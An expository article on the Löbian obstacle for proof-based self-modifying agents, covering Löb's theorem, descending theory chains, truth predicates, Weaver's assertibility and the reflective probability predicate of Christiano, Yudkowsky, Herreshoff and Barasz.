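# Reflectively consistent probability predicates and the Löbian obstacle

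## What is the Löbian obstacle?

A probability predicate is an expression in a formal language that stands for the probability a reasoner assigns to sentences of that same language. It is reflectively consistent if what the reasoner accepts about its own probabilities agrees, to any desired precision, with the probabilities it actually assigns. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz argued that such a predicate can exist. They were looking for a way around the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent that acts only on formal proofs cannot prove that a successor using the same or stronger axioms is sound. A successor is either an agent that the first one builds or a later version of the first agent itself. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem underlies it.

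The Löbian obstacle came up in the study of tiling. An agent tiles if it uses its own standard of action to approve successors that use the same standard, and those successors do the same, indefinitely. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, announced a long draft on the obstacle, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A later project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, treats tiling as one form of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

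### The logic it rests on

A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is a theorem. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual example of a formal theory. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Its axioms describe how these behave and include induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if all its theorems are true. "T ⊢ φ" means "T proves φ".

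PA is about numbers, but numbers can stand in for sentences. Give each symbol a number, and code a string of symbols as one large number, for instance by using the symbols' numbers as exponents of successive primes. A whole proof then becomes a single number too. Whether the number p codes a proof of φ is a matter of mechanical checking, and PA can express any such check. So PA has a sentence that amounts to "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Logicians write it □φ and call □ the provability predicate. For any theory T with computably listed axioms that includes PA, three facts hold:

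- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. (Given the proof, T can verify it by calculation.)
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. (This is D1 again, but now as a theorem of T.)

The list does not include □φ → φ, which means "if φ is provable in T, then φ". The soundness schema for T consists of these statements, one for every sentence φ.

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that refer to themselves. Let F(x) be any formula about a number x, and let s(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n by the number n. The formula F(s(x)) has some code, b. Replacing x with b gives the sentence F(s(b)), and by the definition of s, s(b) is the code of that sentence. So F(s(b)) amounts to "F holds of the code of this sentence", and T proves the equivalence.

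A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the standard model of PA. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. To show this, add to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finitely many of them are true if c is a large enough ordinary number. The extended theory is therefore consistent, so it has a model. A sentence is a theorem of a theory exactly when it is true in all the theory's models, so a truth about the ordinary numbers can be unprovable in PA because it is false in a nonstandard model.

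If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces no contradiction, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency. For each particular n, the enlarged theory proves by calculation that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves that some n does. A theory that proves every instance of a claim and also proves that there is an exception is called ω-inconsistent. All models of the enlarged theory are nonstandard, and the exception is a nonstandard element that does not correspond to any proof anyone could write down.

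### An agent that acts on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has two agents, A0 and A1, and A1 may build A0. A0 reasons in a theory T and has a goal G. It performs an action b only after proving in T that b is safe, meaning that if A0 does b, then either the world reaches G or nothing of importance happens. A1 follows the same rule, so before building A0, it must prove that doing so leads to G or changes nothing of importance.

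A1 can establish a good deal by reading A0's program:

1. For every action b, if A0 does b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If A0 does nothing, nothing of importance happens.

However, A1 wants to show that for every action b, if A0 does b, then b is safe. To get this from line 1, A1 has to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". This step is an instance of the soundness schema for A0's axioms, and A1 cannot justify it by inspecting A0's program, however thoroughly.

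Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires A1 to reason about A0's actions only in general terms, using the quantifier "for every b". A1 therefore cannot run A0's search in advance and check each proof as it turns up. They rule this out because a builder that has already worked out what its successor will do has not built anything smarter than itself.

The same gap appears when the agent compares expected utilities instead of aiming at a fixed goal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback policy and an untrusted component, the suggester. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and uses the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes the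 theorems of T can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback. Suppose the agent considers becoming another agent of the same design. It can prove that each future action will either be the new fallback or come with a proof, in the new agent's theory, that the action is at least as good as the new fallback. To conclude that each action will in fact be at least as good, it must again infer that a statement is true because it is provable.

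Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer their model to expose a difficulty, not as a design for an AI. Fallenstein and Soares concede that reasoning about the world purely by formal logic is unrealistic, but they defend studying it. They argue that logic suits reasoning about source code and that similar problems probably arise outside proof-based systems. How far such problems extend beyond those systems is open to question. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though they add that he gave no positive tiling result on that basis.

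### Löb's theorem

*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) shows in a few lines that T cannot prove its whole soundness schema. Let γ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to ¬□γ ("this sentence is not provable"). The equivalence gives □γ → ¬γ. If T also proved the soundness schema, it would prove □γ → γ, and therefore ¬□γ. Since ¬□γ is equivalent to γ, T would then prove γ and, by D1, □γ, which contradicts ¬□γ.

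This leaves room for a compromise in which T proves the schema for some useful sentences and stays silent on the troublesome ones. Löb's theorem closes it off: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. For the proof, suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence λ for which T proves λ ↔ (□λ → φ), so λ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". T then proves each of these lines:

1. λ → (□λ → φ), from the equivalence.
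2. □(λ → (□λ → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □λ → □(□λ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □λ → (□□λ → □φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □λ → □□λ, by D3.
6. □λ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □λ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition □φ → φ.
8. λ, from line 7 and the equivalence.
9. □λ, from line 8 by D1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

When φ is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses the consistency of T.

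When φ is "b is safe" and A1 reasons in the same T as A0, A1 can prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe. A1 needs this implication for every action open to A0. It could therefore approve A0 by this argument only if every one of those actions were already provably safe, in which case A0's demand for proofs would rule out no actions. Fallenstein and Soares get the equivalent result for expected utility, where the agent would have to prove that the new fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

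The obstacle remains if A0 reasons in a stronger theory T′ that contains all the axioms of T. A1 can prove that T′ proves everything T proves. If A1 could also prove the soundness schema for T′, it could combine the two results to derive the soundness schema for T, which Löb's theorem forbids.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also applies to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than not rewriting. The machine cannot prove the consistency of an identical machine, so it cannot approve one. A less obvious problem is that it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than not rewriting. Without a rewrite, it keeps its current theory, which it cannot prove consistent, and an inconsistent machine might approve any policy, including, by luck, an optimal one.

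Believing that a logic's theorems are true does not remove the obstacle, although the essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that it does. The essay says that an agent that uses a logic must already hold this belief, outside the logic, and that the belief extends to proofs from any source. This is a fair point about a finished proof that can be inspected. But A1 has to decide before A0 has proved anything, so it must use the belief as a premise in a general argument, which means reasoning in T plus the soundness schema for T. If A0 holds the same belief and uses it in the same way, A0 also reasons in that larger theory. A1 then needs soundness for the larger theory, so the same gap remains one level up.

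Very weak theories can escape some of this, because D1 to D3 require some arithmetic. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard studies systems that do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product, and finds that they can verify certain forms of their own consistency. But they cannot prove their canonical reflection principle, which is closer to what A1 needs.

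### Trust that runs down

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker one. Let T₁ be a theory T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀, in the form "for every number n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Let T₂ be T₁ together with the schema for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₂ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, and that successor can approve one that reasons in T₀. The last agent cannot approve a successor that reasons in T₀ or anything stronger. Fallenstein and Soares work through the case where T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent that begins with T₇ can rewrite itself at most seven times.

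Ordinals extend the chain by continuing the counting numbers: after all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω+1, and so on. T+ω has the axioms of every T+n with n finite, and an agent that reasons in it can approve a successor in T+n for any finite n. But the agent must choose a particular n when it hands over, and from then on the countdown is finite. Starting from a larger ordinal only delays this choice, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

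Each step down also reduces the mathematics a successor can prove. For example, a successor that uses PA instead of PA+1 loses a theorem about the hydra game. In this game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the monster dies after finitely many cuts whatever the player does. PA proves this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 proves it for all heights because PA can show that it has a proof for each height, and the added schema lets PA+1 infer that the result is true for each height.

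### Four demands, and one that nobody can meet

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff list four properties they would want from a better system. The first, indefinitely tiling trust, is that an agent can approve successors that approve their own successors, with no limit on the number of generations. Weaver (2013) illustrates the other three in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, using a machine M that may act once it has verified some sentence φ.

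Naturalistic trust concerns other reasoners in the world. If M builds an assistant that proves theorems in M's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ, M learns that φ is provable (□φ). M cannot infer φ from this, so it must check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Reflective trust raises the same problem for M's own reasoning, since M may have a short proof that a proof of φ exists while the proof of φ itself is astronomically long. Weaver points out that one could patch both cases by letting a proof of □φ license whatever a proof of φ licenses. But if M proves only "φ or □φ", it has proved neither half and still may not act.

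Reflectively coherent quantified belief requires an agent that can prove "for every n, I can prove φ(n)" to also be able to prove "for every n, φ(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent theory that includes PA and has computably listed axioms meets this requirement. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". By considering two cases, the theory can prove that every φ(n) is provable. If n codes no such proof, a finite calculation proves φ(n). If n does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). To meet the requirement, the theory would also have to prove "for every n, φ(n)", which states its own consistency.

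The result matters for the 2013 draft, which attributes this property to one of its workarounds, the descending sequence of theories described below. That can be true only in a weaker sense, where "provable" means provable in the next theory in the sequence, not in the theory that is doing the proving.

Weaver's own remedy is a new predicate, "is assertible", under a logic without the law of excluded middle (the principle that every statement or its negation holds). His system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no general step from "φ is assertible" to φ, and so stays clear of Löb. If the arithmetic underneath is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, nor proves such a sentence assertible. That guarantee does not cover sentences that themselves mention assertibility, and an agent judging a successor that acts on assertibility would have to reason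 with those. (Adding a truth predicate instead runs into Tarski's theorem that no consistent theory of this strength can define its own truth.)

### Two workarounds

The first workaround replaces the countdown with an endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, ... in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. Without further restrictions this fails, because T₀ can show that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ when all the indices are raised by 1. T₀ therefore proves its own soundness, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by making the schema in Tₙ apply only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in Z, where Z is a theory so strong that the Tₙ cannot prove it consistent, such as the set theory ZF when the sequence starts from PA. Each theory can verify its own condition by calculation, but none can prove that the condition holds for all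 n, which blocks the argument from raising indices. However, T₀ now proves the false statement that the condition fails for some n, and hence that Z is inconsistent, while also proving for each particular n that the condition holds. T₀ is therefore ω-inconsistent and has only nonstandard models. Fallenstein and Soares report a later sequence by Benja Fallenstein whose theories are all sound, but each proves the next one sound only for claims of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where ψ can be checked by computation. In a computable environment, "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ" is such a claim.

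The second workaround, parametric polymorphism, keeps a single theory and adds a constant κ, a number that the axioms leave almost entirely unspecified. Under the new schema, if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ. The theory can be proved consistent by induction on the value of κ in the standard model. If κ is 0, the schema holds trivially. If the axioms hold with κ = n, then so does every theorem, which is what the schema requires when κ = n+1. So κ may be any finite number. When A0 proves an action safe for κ steps, A1 can conclude that it is safe for at least κ−1 steps, and can build A0 on the condition that κ is positive. Viewed from outside the theory, the agents are safe for any chosen finite number of steps, because κ can be arbitrarily large. But A1 cannot prove within the theory that κ is positive, so it must carry this condition through all its reasoning.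 It is also hard to say what κ would measure, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe such a theory.

According to MIRI's abstract of the draft, these methods show that the obstacle can be avoided but only partly solve the puzzles about rational coherence. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of this machinery, the step from "φ is provable" to φ, in HOL4, a program for developing and checking formal proofs. They assumed a large cardinal, an infinite set of enormous size, to construct a model of the program's logic within that logic. With an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they extended the method to model polymorphism, an offshoot of the κ device. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such cardinals exist.

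## Why can a truth predicate not remove the obstacle?

The natural way for A1 to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe" is through the notion of truth: whatever A0 proves is true, and if "b is safe" is true, then b is safe. To put this formally, add to the language a predicate True that applies to codes of sentences, and write 'φ' for the code of φ. The argument has two premises:

- Soundness: for every sentence x, if T proves x, then True(x).
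- Disquotation: True('φ') ↔ φ, for each sentence φ.

With a truth predicate, soundness can be stated as one sentence about all theorems rather than as a schema with a separate statement for each φ. Disquotation is still a schema. A1 uses only its left-to-right half, True('φ') → φ, to get from truth to safety. The converse, φ → True('φ'), helps with soundness, because A1 must show that the axioms are true before it can show that the theorems are.

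Together the two premises imply the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem a consistent T cannot prove both of them about itself. Theories of truth differ in which premise they give up and how much of it they can keep.

### Tarski's theorem

Disquotation fails even without soundness. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence G, the liar, for which T proves G ↔ ¬True('G'), so G means "this sentence is not true". Disquotation for G is True('G') ↔ G. Together they imply the contradiction True('G') ↔ ¬True('G'). So no consistent theory with the diagonal lemma proves disquotation for every sentence of its own language, whether True is a formula of arithmetic or a new symbol with its own axioms. Alfred Tarski published the result in 1933. Its best-known consequence is that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of codes of true arithmetic sentences.

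Since A1 needs only True('φ') → φ, it might try to keep that half of disquotation for all sentences and drop the converse. For the liar sentence G, this half gives True('G') → G, and G implies ¬True('G'). So T proves ¬True('G'), and therefore proves G. T also proves that G is provable in T, so it proves that one of its theorems is not true. A1 can then refute the soundness of T.

### Truth for a lower language

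Tarski's remedy is to let True apply only to sentences that do not contain True, which excludes the liar. The theory CT adds axioms to PA that define the truth of a compound sentence by the truth of its parts: a negation is true if and only if the negated sentence is not, "for every n, φ(n)" is true if and only if each instance is, and so on. CT also allows induction for formulas that contain True. It proves by induction on the length of a proof that PA is sound, since every axiom of PA is true and every rule preserves truth. An agent that reasons in CT can therefore approve a successor that reasons in PA.

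Disquotation for the sentences of PA would not have been enough to prove that PA is sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), it adds no new theorems about numbers to PA, whereas soundness implies that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The axioms for compound sentences add none either, unless some induction covers formulas with True. If one adds the soundness of PA to them directly, the new theorems about numbers are exactly those of PA+1, PA+2 and so on taken together, which is PA+ω in the earlier chain of ever stronger theories. One truth predicate therefore moves the agent infinitely many steps up the chain, but not off it.

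A successor that reasons in CT will use sentences that contain True, and CT's predicate does not apply to those sentences. Its builder needs a second truth predicate for the language that contains the first, and each successor must again be at least one level below its builder. Weaver describes the same problem for a single machine, which may have proved that it can prove φ and still be unable to infer φ, because the proof of φ would use the truth predicate.

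Albert Visser studied a hierarchy of truth predicates whose levels go down forever. In his sequence True₀, True₁, True₂, ..., each predicate applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers. The theory is consistent, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many of the predicates, and one can interpret any finite number of them by starting with the highest-numbered. But the whole theory has no standard model. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence of theories has the same defect.

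### Predicates that apply to themselves

The alternative is to let True apply to sentences that contain True and to weaken its laws. Some weakening is unavoidable, because the twelve platitudes about truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard analysed are jointly inconsistent (Scharp 2020, *Conceptual engineering for truth*).

Vann McGee showed that deleting only the instances of disquotation that cause contradictions does not determine a single theory. There are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of instances, and some of them prove falsehoods about numbers. If ψ is any sentence of arithmetic that PA neither proves nor refutes, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ equivalent to True('λ') ↔ ψ. Disquotation for λ is then equivalent to True('λ') ↔ (True('λ') ↔ ψ), which by ordinary logic is equivalent to ψ. Any undecided sentence, including the false claim that PA is inconsistent,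 therefore follows from some instance of disquotation.

Saul Kripke's 1975 theory leaves some sentences without a truth value. It starts with the true and false equations between numbers and assigns further truth values in stages. A conjunction becomes true once both parts are true, and "for every n, φ(n)" becomes true once every instance is. True('φ') becomes true once φ is true, and ¬True('φ') becomes true once ¬φ is. This continues through infinitely many stages until nothing changes. The liar sentence G never gets a value, because G could become true only after ¬G had, and ¬G only after G had. At the end, φ and True('φ') always have the same status, so the theory keeps much of disquotation.

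Kripke's construction leaves some general claims about truth without a truth value. For example, it never makes a sentence and its negation both true, yet the claim "no sentence is true together with its negation" has no value, because its instance for the liar sentence has none. In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, Christiano and his co-authors object that such languages have no predicate to test whether a sentence is undefined. There is also no bound on how many sentences stay undefined, and for anyone interested in self-reference, these include statements about many useful properties as well as occasional paradoxes.

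The Kripke–Feferman theory, KF, describes Kripke's notion of truth from outside, in ordinary logic. KF proves that the liar is true if and only if its negation is. With the added axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, which holds in Kripke's construction, KF also proves that the liar is not true. This is equivalent to the liar itself, so the extended theory proves the liar, proves that the liar is not true, and thus refutes its own soundness. Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten avoid the mismatch by using Kripke's partial logic for the reasoning as well. Their theory proves considerably less than KF, even about plain arithmetic.

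Friedman and Sheard's theory, FS, keeps ordinary logic. Its axioms for compound sentences are those of CT, extended to sentences that contain True. In place of disquotation it has two rules: from a proof of φ, infer True('φ'), and from a proof of True('φ'), infer φ. These rules apply only to finished proofs, not inside a conditional. To use the second rule, A1 would need a proof that "b is safe" is true, but it has only a conditional about what A0 will have proved if it acts.

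FS also turns out to be ω-inconsistent, by a theorem that McGee proved in 1985. For any sentence σ, let σ₀ be σ itself, and let σₙ₊₁ be the sentence True('σₙ'). The diagonal lemma lets us choose σ so that it is equivalent to "for some n, σₙ is not true". Then:

1. If ¬σ, then every σₙ is true. In particular σ₀ is true, so ¬σ → True('σ').
2. If True('σ'), then "for some n, σₙ is not true" is true as well, because FS proves it equivalent to σ. By the axioms for negation and quantifiers, there is some n for which "σₙ is true" is not true. That sentence is σₙ₊₁, so σ follows. Hence True('σ') → σ.
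3. By lines 1 and 2, ¬σ implies σ, so FS proves σ.
4. From the proof of σ, the first rule gives True('σ'), which is σ₁. Applying the rule again gives True('σ₁'), and so on, so FS proves for each particular n that σₙ is true.

But σ amounts to the claim that some σₙ is not true. Worse for an agent, FS can prove in general that every σₙ is one of its own theorems, since line 4 is a mechanical procedure. Together with σ, this yields "some theorem of FS is not true". Barrio and Picollo (2013) conclude in *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages* that supporters of FS must regard their own theory as unsound.

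This is less damaging if one cares only about numbers, because everything FS proves about plain arithmetic is correct. The trouble also arises only when proofs can use the two rules without limit. If a proof may use each rule at most a fixed number of times, the resulting theory has a standard model. Barrio and Picollo build one by letting True apply to any set of sentences, replacing that set with the sentences that hold under this interpretation, and repeating the replacement enough times. Their main result concerns second-order arithmetic, whose quantifiers also range over all sets of numbers. Second-order arithmetic has only the standard model, so the second-order version of FS is consistent but has no model. An agent that reasoned in FS would be right about arithmetic, but by its own theory it should distrust a successor that reasoned in FS.

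### Weaver's argument from Löb's theorem

Weaver's argument covers all these theories at once and does not use the liar paradox. Let S⁺ be any consistent extension of the agent's theory S, with any new predicates and computably listed axioms. Löb's theorem applies to S⁺ as it does to S, so S⁺ cannot prove its own soundness schema. Therefore no notion of truth, partial or otherwise, can give A1 the general step from "φ is provable" to φ for the theory in which A1 itself reasons.

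The argument applies even where Tarski's theorem does not rule out disquotation. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed quantifier complexity, and it proves disquotation for them. Suppose every sentence "b is safe" falls below such a limit. A1 then has disquotation for these sentences, but it still needs the premise "every theorem of T below this limit is true". Since 0 = 1 is also below the limit, this premise implies that T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

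### Assertibility

Weaver therefore replaces truth with assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, meaning a proof in the informal sense rather than a derivation in one particular system. As('φ') means that φ is assertible. Weaver takes φ → As('φ') as an axiom because anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one. Assertibility distributes over implication, and "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible if and only if each instance is. He leaves out As('φ') → φ because adopting it would mean affirming that all proofs are sound at once, including those that rely on this principle.

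Let L be equivalent to ¬As('L'). If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by φ → As('φ') it is assertible. So ¬L is a theorem, and ¬L is assertible. This argument does not reach a contradiction. With As('L') → L it would, because ¬L would then imply that L is not assertible, which is L again. The law of excluded middle would also make 0 = 1 assertible. If L is assertible, then L and ¬L are both assertible, and hence so is 0 = 1. If L is not assertible, then L holds, which contradicts ¬L, so 0 = 1 is again assertible. Weaver therefore does not assume the law for sentences that contain As.

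To prove that all its theorems are assertible, the system needs one more axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. The principle φ → As('φ') shows that the new axiom is assertible too, and induction along the lines of a proof extends this to every theorem. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot infer "the system is consistent" from "it is assertible that the system is consistent".

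Under what Weaver calls the box rule, if φ would justify an agent's action, so would As('φ'), which means that φ is assertible. If an assistant reports a proof of φ, then φ is assertible, and the agent may act without checking the proof. The statement "φ or φ is provable", which made the simpler fix fail, now implies As('φ'). If the agent proves that φ(n) is provable for every n, it can infer that "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible and act on that.

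The rule can be unsafe if the underlying arithmetic has a false axiom. Weaver's example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system proves that 0 = 1 is provable and hence assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, so the box rule would permit any action.

Assertibility helps less with agents that build other agents. Weaver points out that a builder has to endorse every judgement its successor might make, rather than a single reported theorem. A builder can avoid this by letting the second machine prove theorems but not act. For successors that do act, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The i-th agent acts only if it can prove that the action makes the goal κᵢ-fold assertible, meaning that "it is assertible that" is repeated κᵢ times before "the goal is reached". The first agent knows that whatever the second one proves is assertible,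 which adds one repetition to the second agent's κ₂. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, building the second agent meets the first agent's standard, provided the first agent can also prove that the second will act at all.

All the agents reason in the same system, which the descending chain did not allow. But κ₁ cannot be an ordinary number, because it must be possible to count down from it forever. Weaver concedes that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard one. The first agent also does not prove that the goal will be reached, only that statement with κ₁ repetitions of "it is assertible that" in front, and Weaver's system has no general principle for removing them.

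### What a substitute for truth would need

Christiano and his co-authors look for a substitute in probabilities. Whatever takes the place of truth has to meet these requirements:

- It applies to sentences of its own language, including those that mention it. Otherwise each successor needs a weaker theory than its builder.
- It is close enough to disquotational to guide action. An agent that accepts "b is safe" under the new notion must have reason to treat b as safe, and assertibility gives it such a reason only by decree.
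- It supports claims about all sentences at once. A1 has to endorse everything that A0 might prove, before A0 has proved any of it.
- The agent can believe that the notion has these properties. FS fails here, since an agent that uses it can prove that some of its own theorems are untrue. Löb's theorem also rules out a proof that everything provable is so, so the agent will have to settle for believing something weaker.

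## How can a probability predicate speak of itself without contradiction?

Disquotation requires True('φ') and φ to have the same truth value. Probability has no such requirement, since "the coin lands heads" can be true and still have a probability of only 1/2. Abram Demski made this point in a 2009 mailing-list post, *self-referential probability theory*. One cannot infer from a sentence X that X has probability 1, or from its negation that X has probability 0, so the most obvious translation of the liar paradox into probabilities does not produce a contradiction.

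A predicate that is only required to obey the laws of probability can apply to sentences about itself without contradiction. But it is of little use to an agent, because those laws do not require it to describe the probabilities the agent actually assigns. Requiring it to describe them exactly can lead to a contradiction.

### Two levels of probability

Let T be a theory whose language can express arithmetic and has names for the rational numbers, and add a function symbol P to the language. For every sentence φ of the extended language, including those that contain P, the term P('φ') stands for a number. T has no axioms about this number, so P('φ') may be 0.2 in one model of T and 0.9 in another.

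Outside the language, a function P assigns a real number P(φ) to each sentence φ. P(φ) is the actual probability of φ, and P('φ'), with quotation marks, is the term inside the language that is supposed to refer to it.

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it obeys the probability laws and gives logical truths probability 1. One can picture a total weight of 1 spread over models, with P(φ) as the combined weight of the models in which φ is true. A contradiction is true in no model, so its probability is 0. Equivalent sentences are true in the same models, so they have the same probability. Every model makes ψ either true or false, so P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). If all the weight is on models of T, every theorem of T has probability 1.

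Sentences about P('φ') get their probabilities in the same way. P(P('φ') > 1/2) is the weight of the models in which the term P('φ') has a value above 1/2. An assignment can therefore give statements about its own values probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and it can also give high probability to false ones. Coherence alone allows P(φ) = 1 together with P(P('φ') = 1) = 0, where φ has probability 1 but the statement that it does has probability 0. A further condition is needed to relate P's actual values to the probabilities of statements about them.

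### Why exact self-knowledge fails

The obvious tie is that if P(φ) = p, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P('φ') = p". Philosophers call principles of this kind introspection. The diagonal lemma refutes it with a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "P('G') < 1":

1. Suppose P(G) = 1. By introspection, P is certain that P('G') = 1. But that is the negation of G, so P(G) = 0.
2. Suppose P(G) = p, with p below 1. By introspection, P is certain that P('G') = p, and hence that P('G') < 1. But that is G, so P(G) = 1.

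Both cases end in contradiction. (If p is irrational and the language has no name for it, a rational upper bound between p and 1 serves just as well.)

Such sentences can also arise outside logic. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, adapts a story by Hilary Greaves about Alice, who is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her if and only if she seems to lack confidence, and she cannot pretend. She will therefore get the promotion exactly if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2.

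One could ban sentences of this kind by treating "the probability of ... is at least 1/2" as an operator like "not", which attaches to a sentence and forms a longer one. Several logics for reasoning about knowledge and games do this. But Campbell-Moore (2015) points out in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* that the language can then no longer easily generalise over sentences. It cannot express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", because that means "there is a sentence x to which Billy gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1". An agent that judges a successor needs such generalisations. Once a language with arithmetic has a predicate that applies to codes of sentences, the diagonal lemma guarantees that it contains self-referential sentences.

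### The outer reflection principle

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz keep coherence and weaken introspection. Their outer reflection principle states that for every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If P(φ) lies strictly between two rationals a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that a < P(φ) < b. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow, so P represents its own values to any finite precision. The bounds may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the condition also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1. If P(φ) = 1, for instance, one can take a = 0.999 and b = 2.

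The principle has a contrapositive with weak inequalities:

If P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P assigns positive probability to the sentence "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b", then the sentence is true. This follows from the outer reflection principle. If P(φ) is above b, the principle implies that P assigns probability 1 to "P('φ') > b", and therefore probability 0 to "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b". The same argument applies if P(φ) is below a.

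The difference between strict and weak inequalities prevents the liar paradox. Let c be a rational number with 0 < c ≤ 1, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < c".

1. If P(G) < c, P is certain that P('G') < c. That is G, so P(G) = 1, which is not below c.
2. If P(G) > c, P is certain that P('G') > c. That implies that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which is not above c.
3. If P(G) = c, the principle places P('G') between c − ε and c + ε for every positive rational ε, and implies nothing about which side of c it is on.

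The only remaining possibility is P(G) = c, and it leads to no contradiction. The outer reflection principle applies only to open intervals, so it does not require P to assign probability 1 to P('G') = c. Exact introspection would require this, which would make G false and P(G) equal to 0.

The principle is this strong only because φ may contain the symbol P. In the first draft, the main theorem covered only the sentences of the original language. A reader pointed out that an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would then satisfy it trivially. The reply was that the restriction was a misprint and the proof covered the full language. When all sentences are included, a sentence G equivalent to "P('G') < 0.5" rules out such assignments, because G can have neither probability 0 nor 1. Showing that a suitable P exists requires a separate proof, which uses a fixed-point theorem.

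### A probability just under 0.3

Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explains the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The statement is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%.

Formally, let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3". By the three cases above, P(G) = 0.3. Since G and "P('G') < 0.3" are equivalent, they have the same probability, so

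P(P('G') < 0.3) = 0.3.

P assigns the remaining 0.7 to "P('G') ≥ 0.3". It also assigns probability 1 to P('G') lying between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and does the same for any closer bounds on either side of 0.3. All of the probability is therefore on values extremely close to 0.3, with 30% on values below it. Yudkowsky puts the other 70% on "a tiny bit over", though the principle also allows some of it to fall on exactly 0.3.

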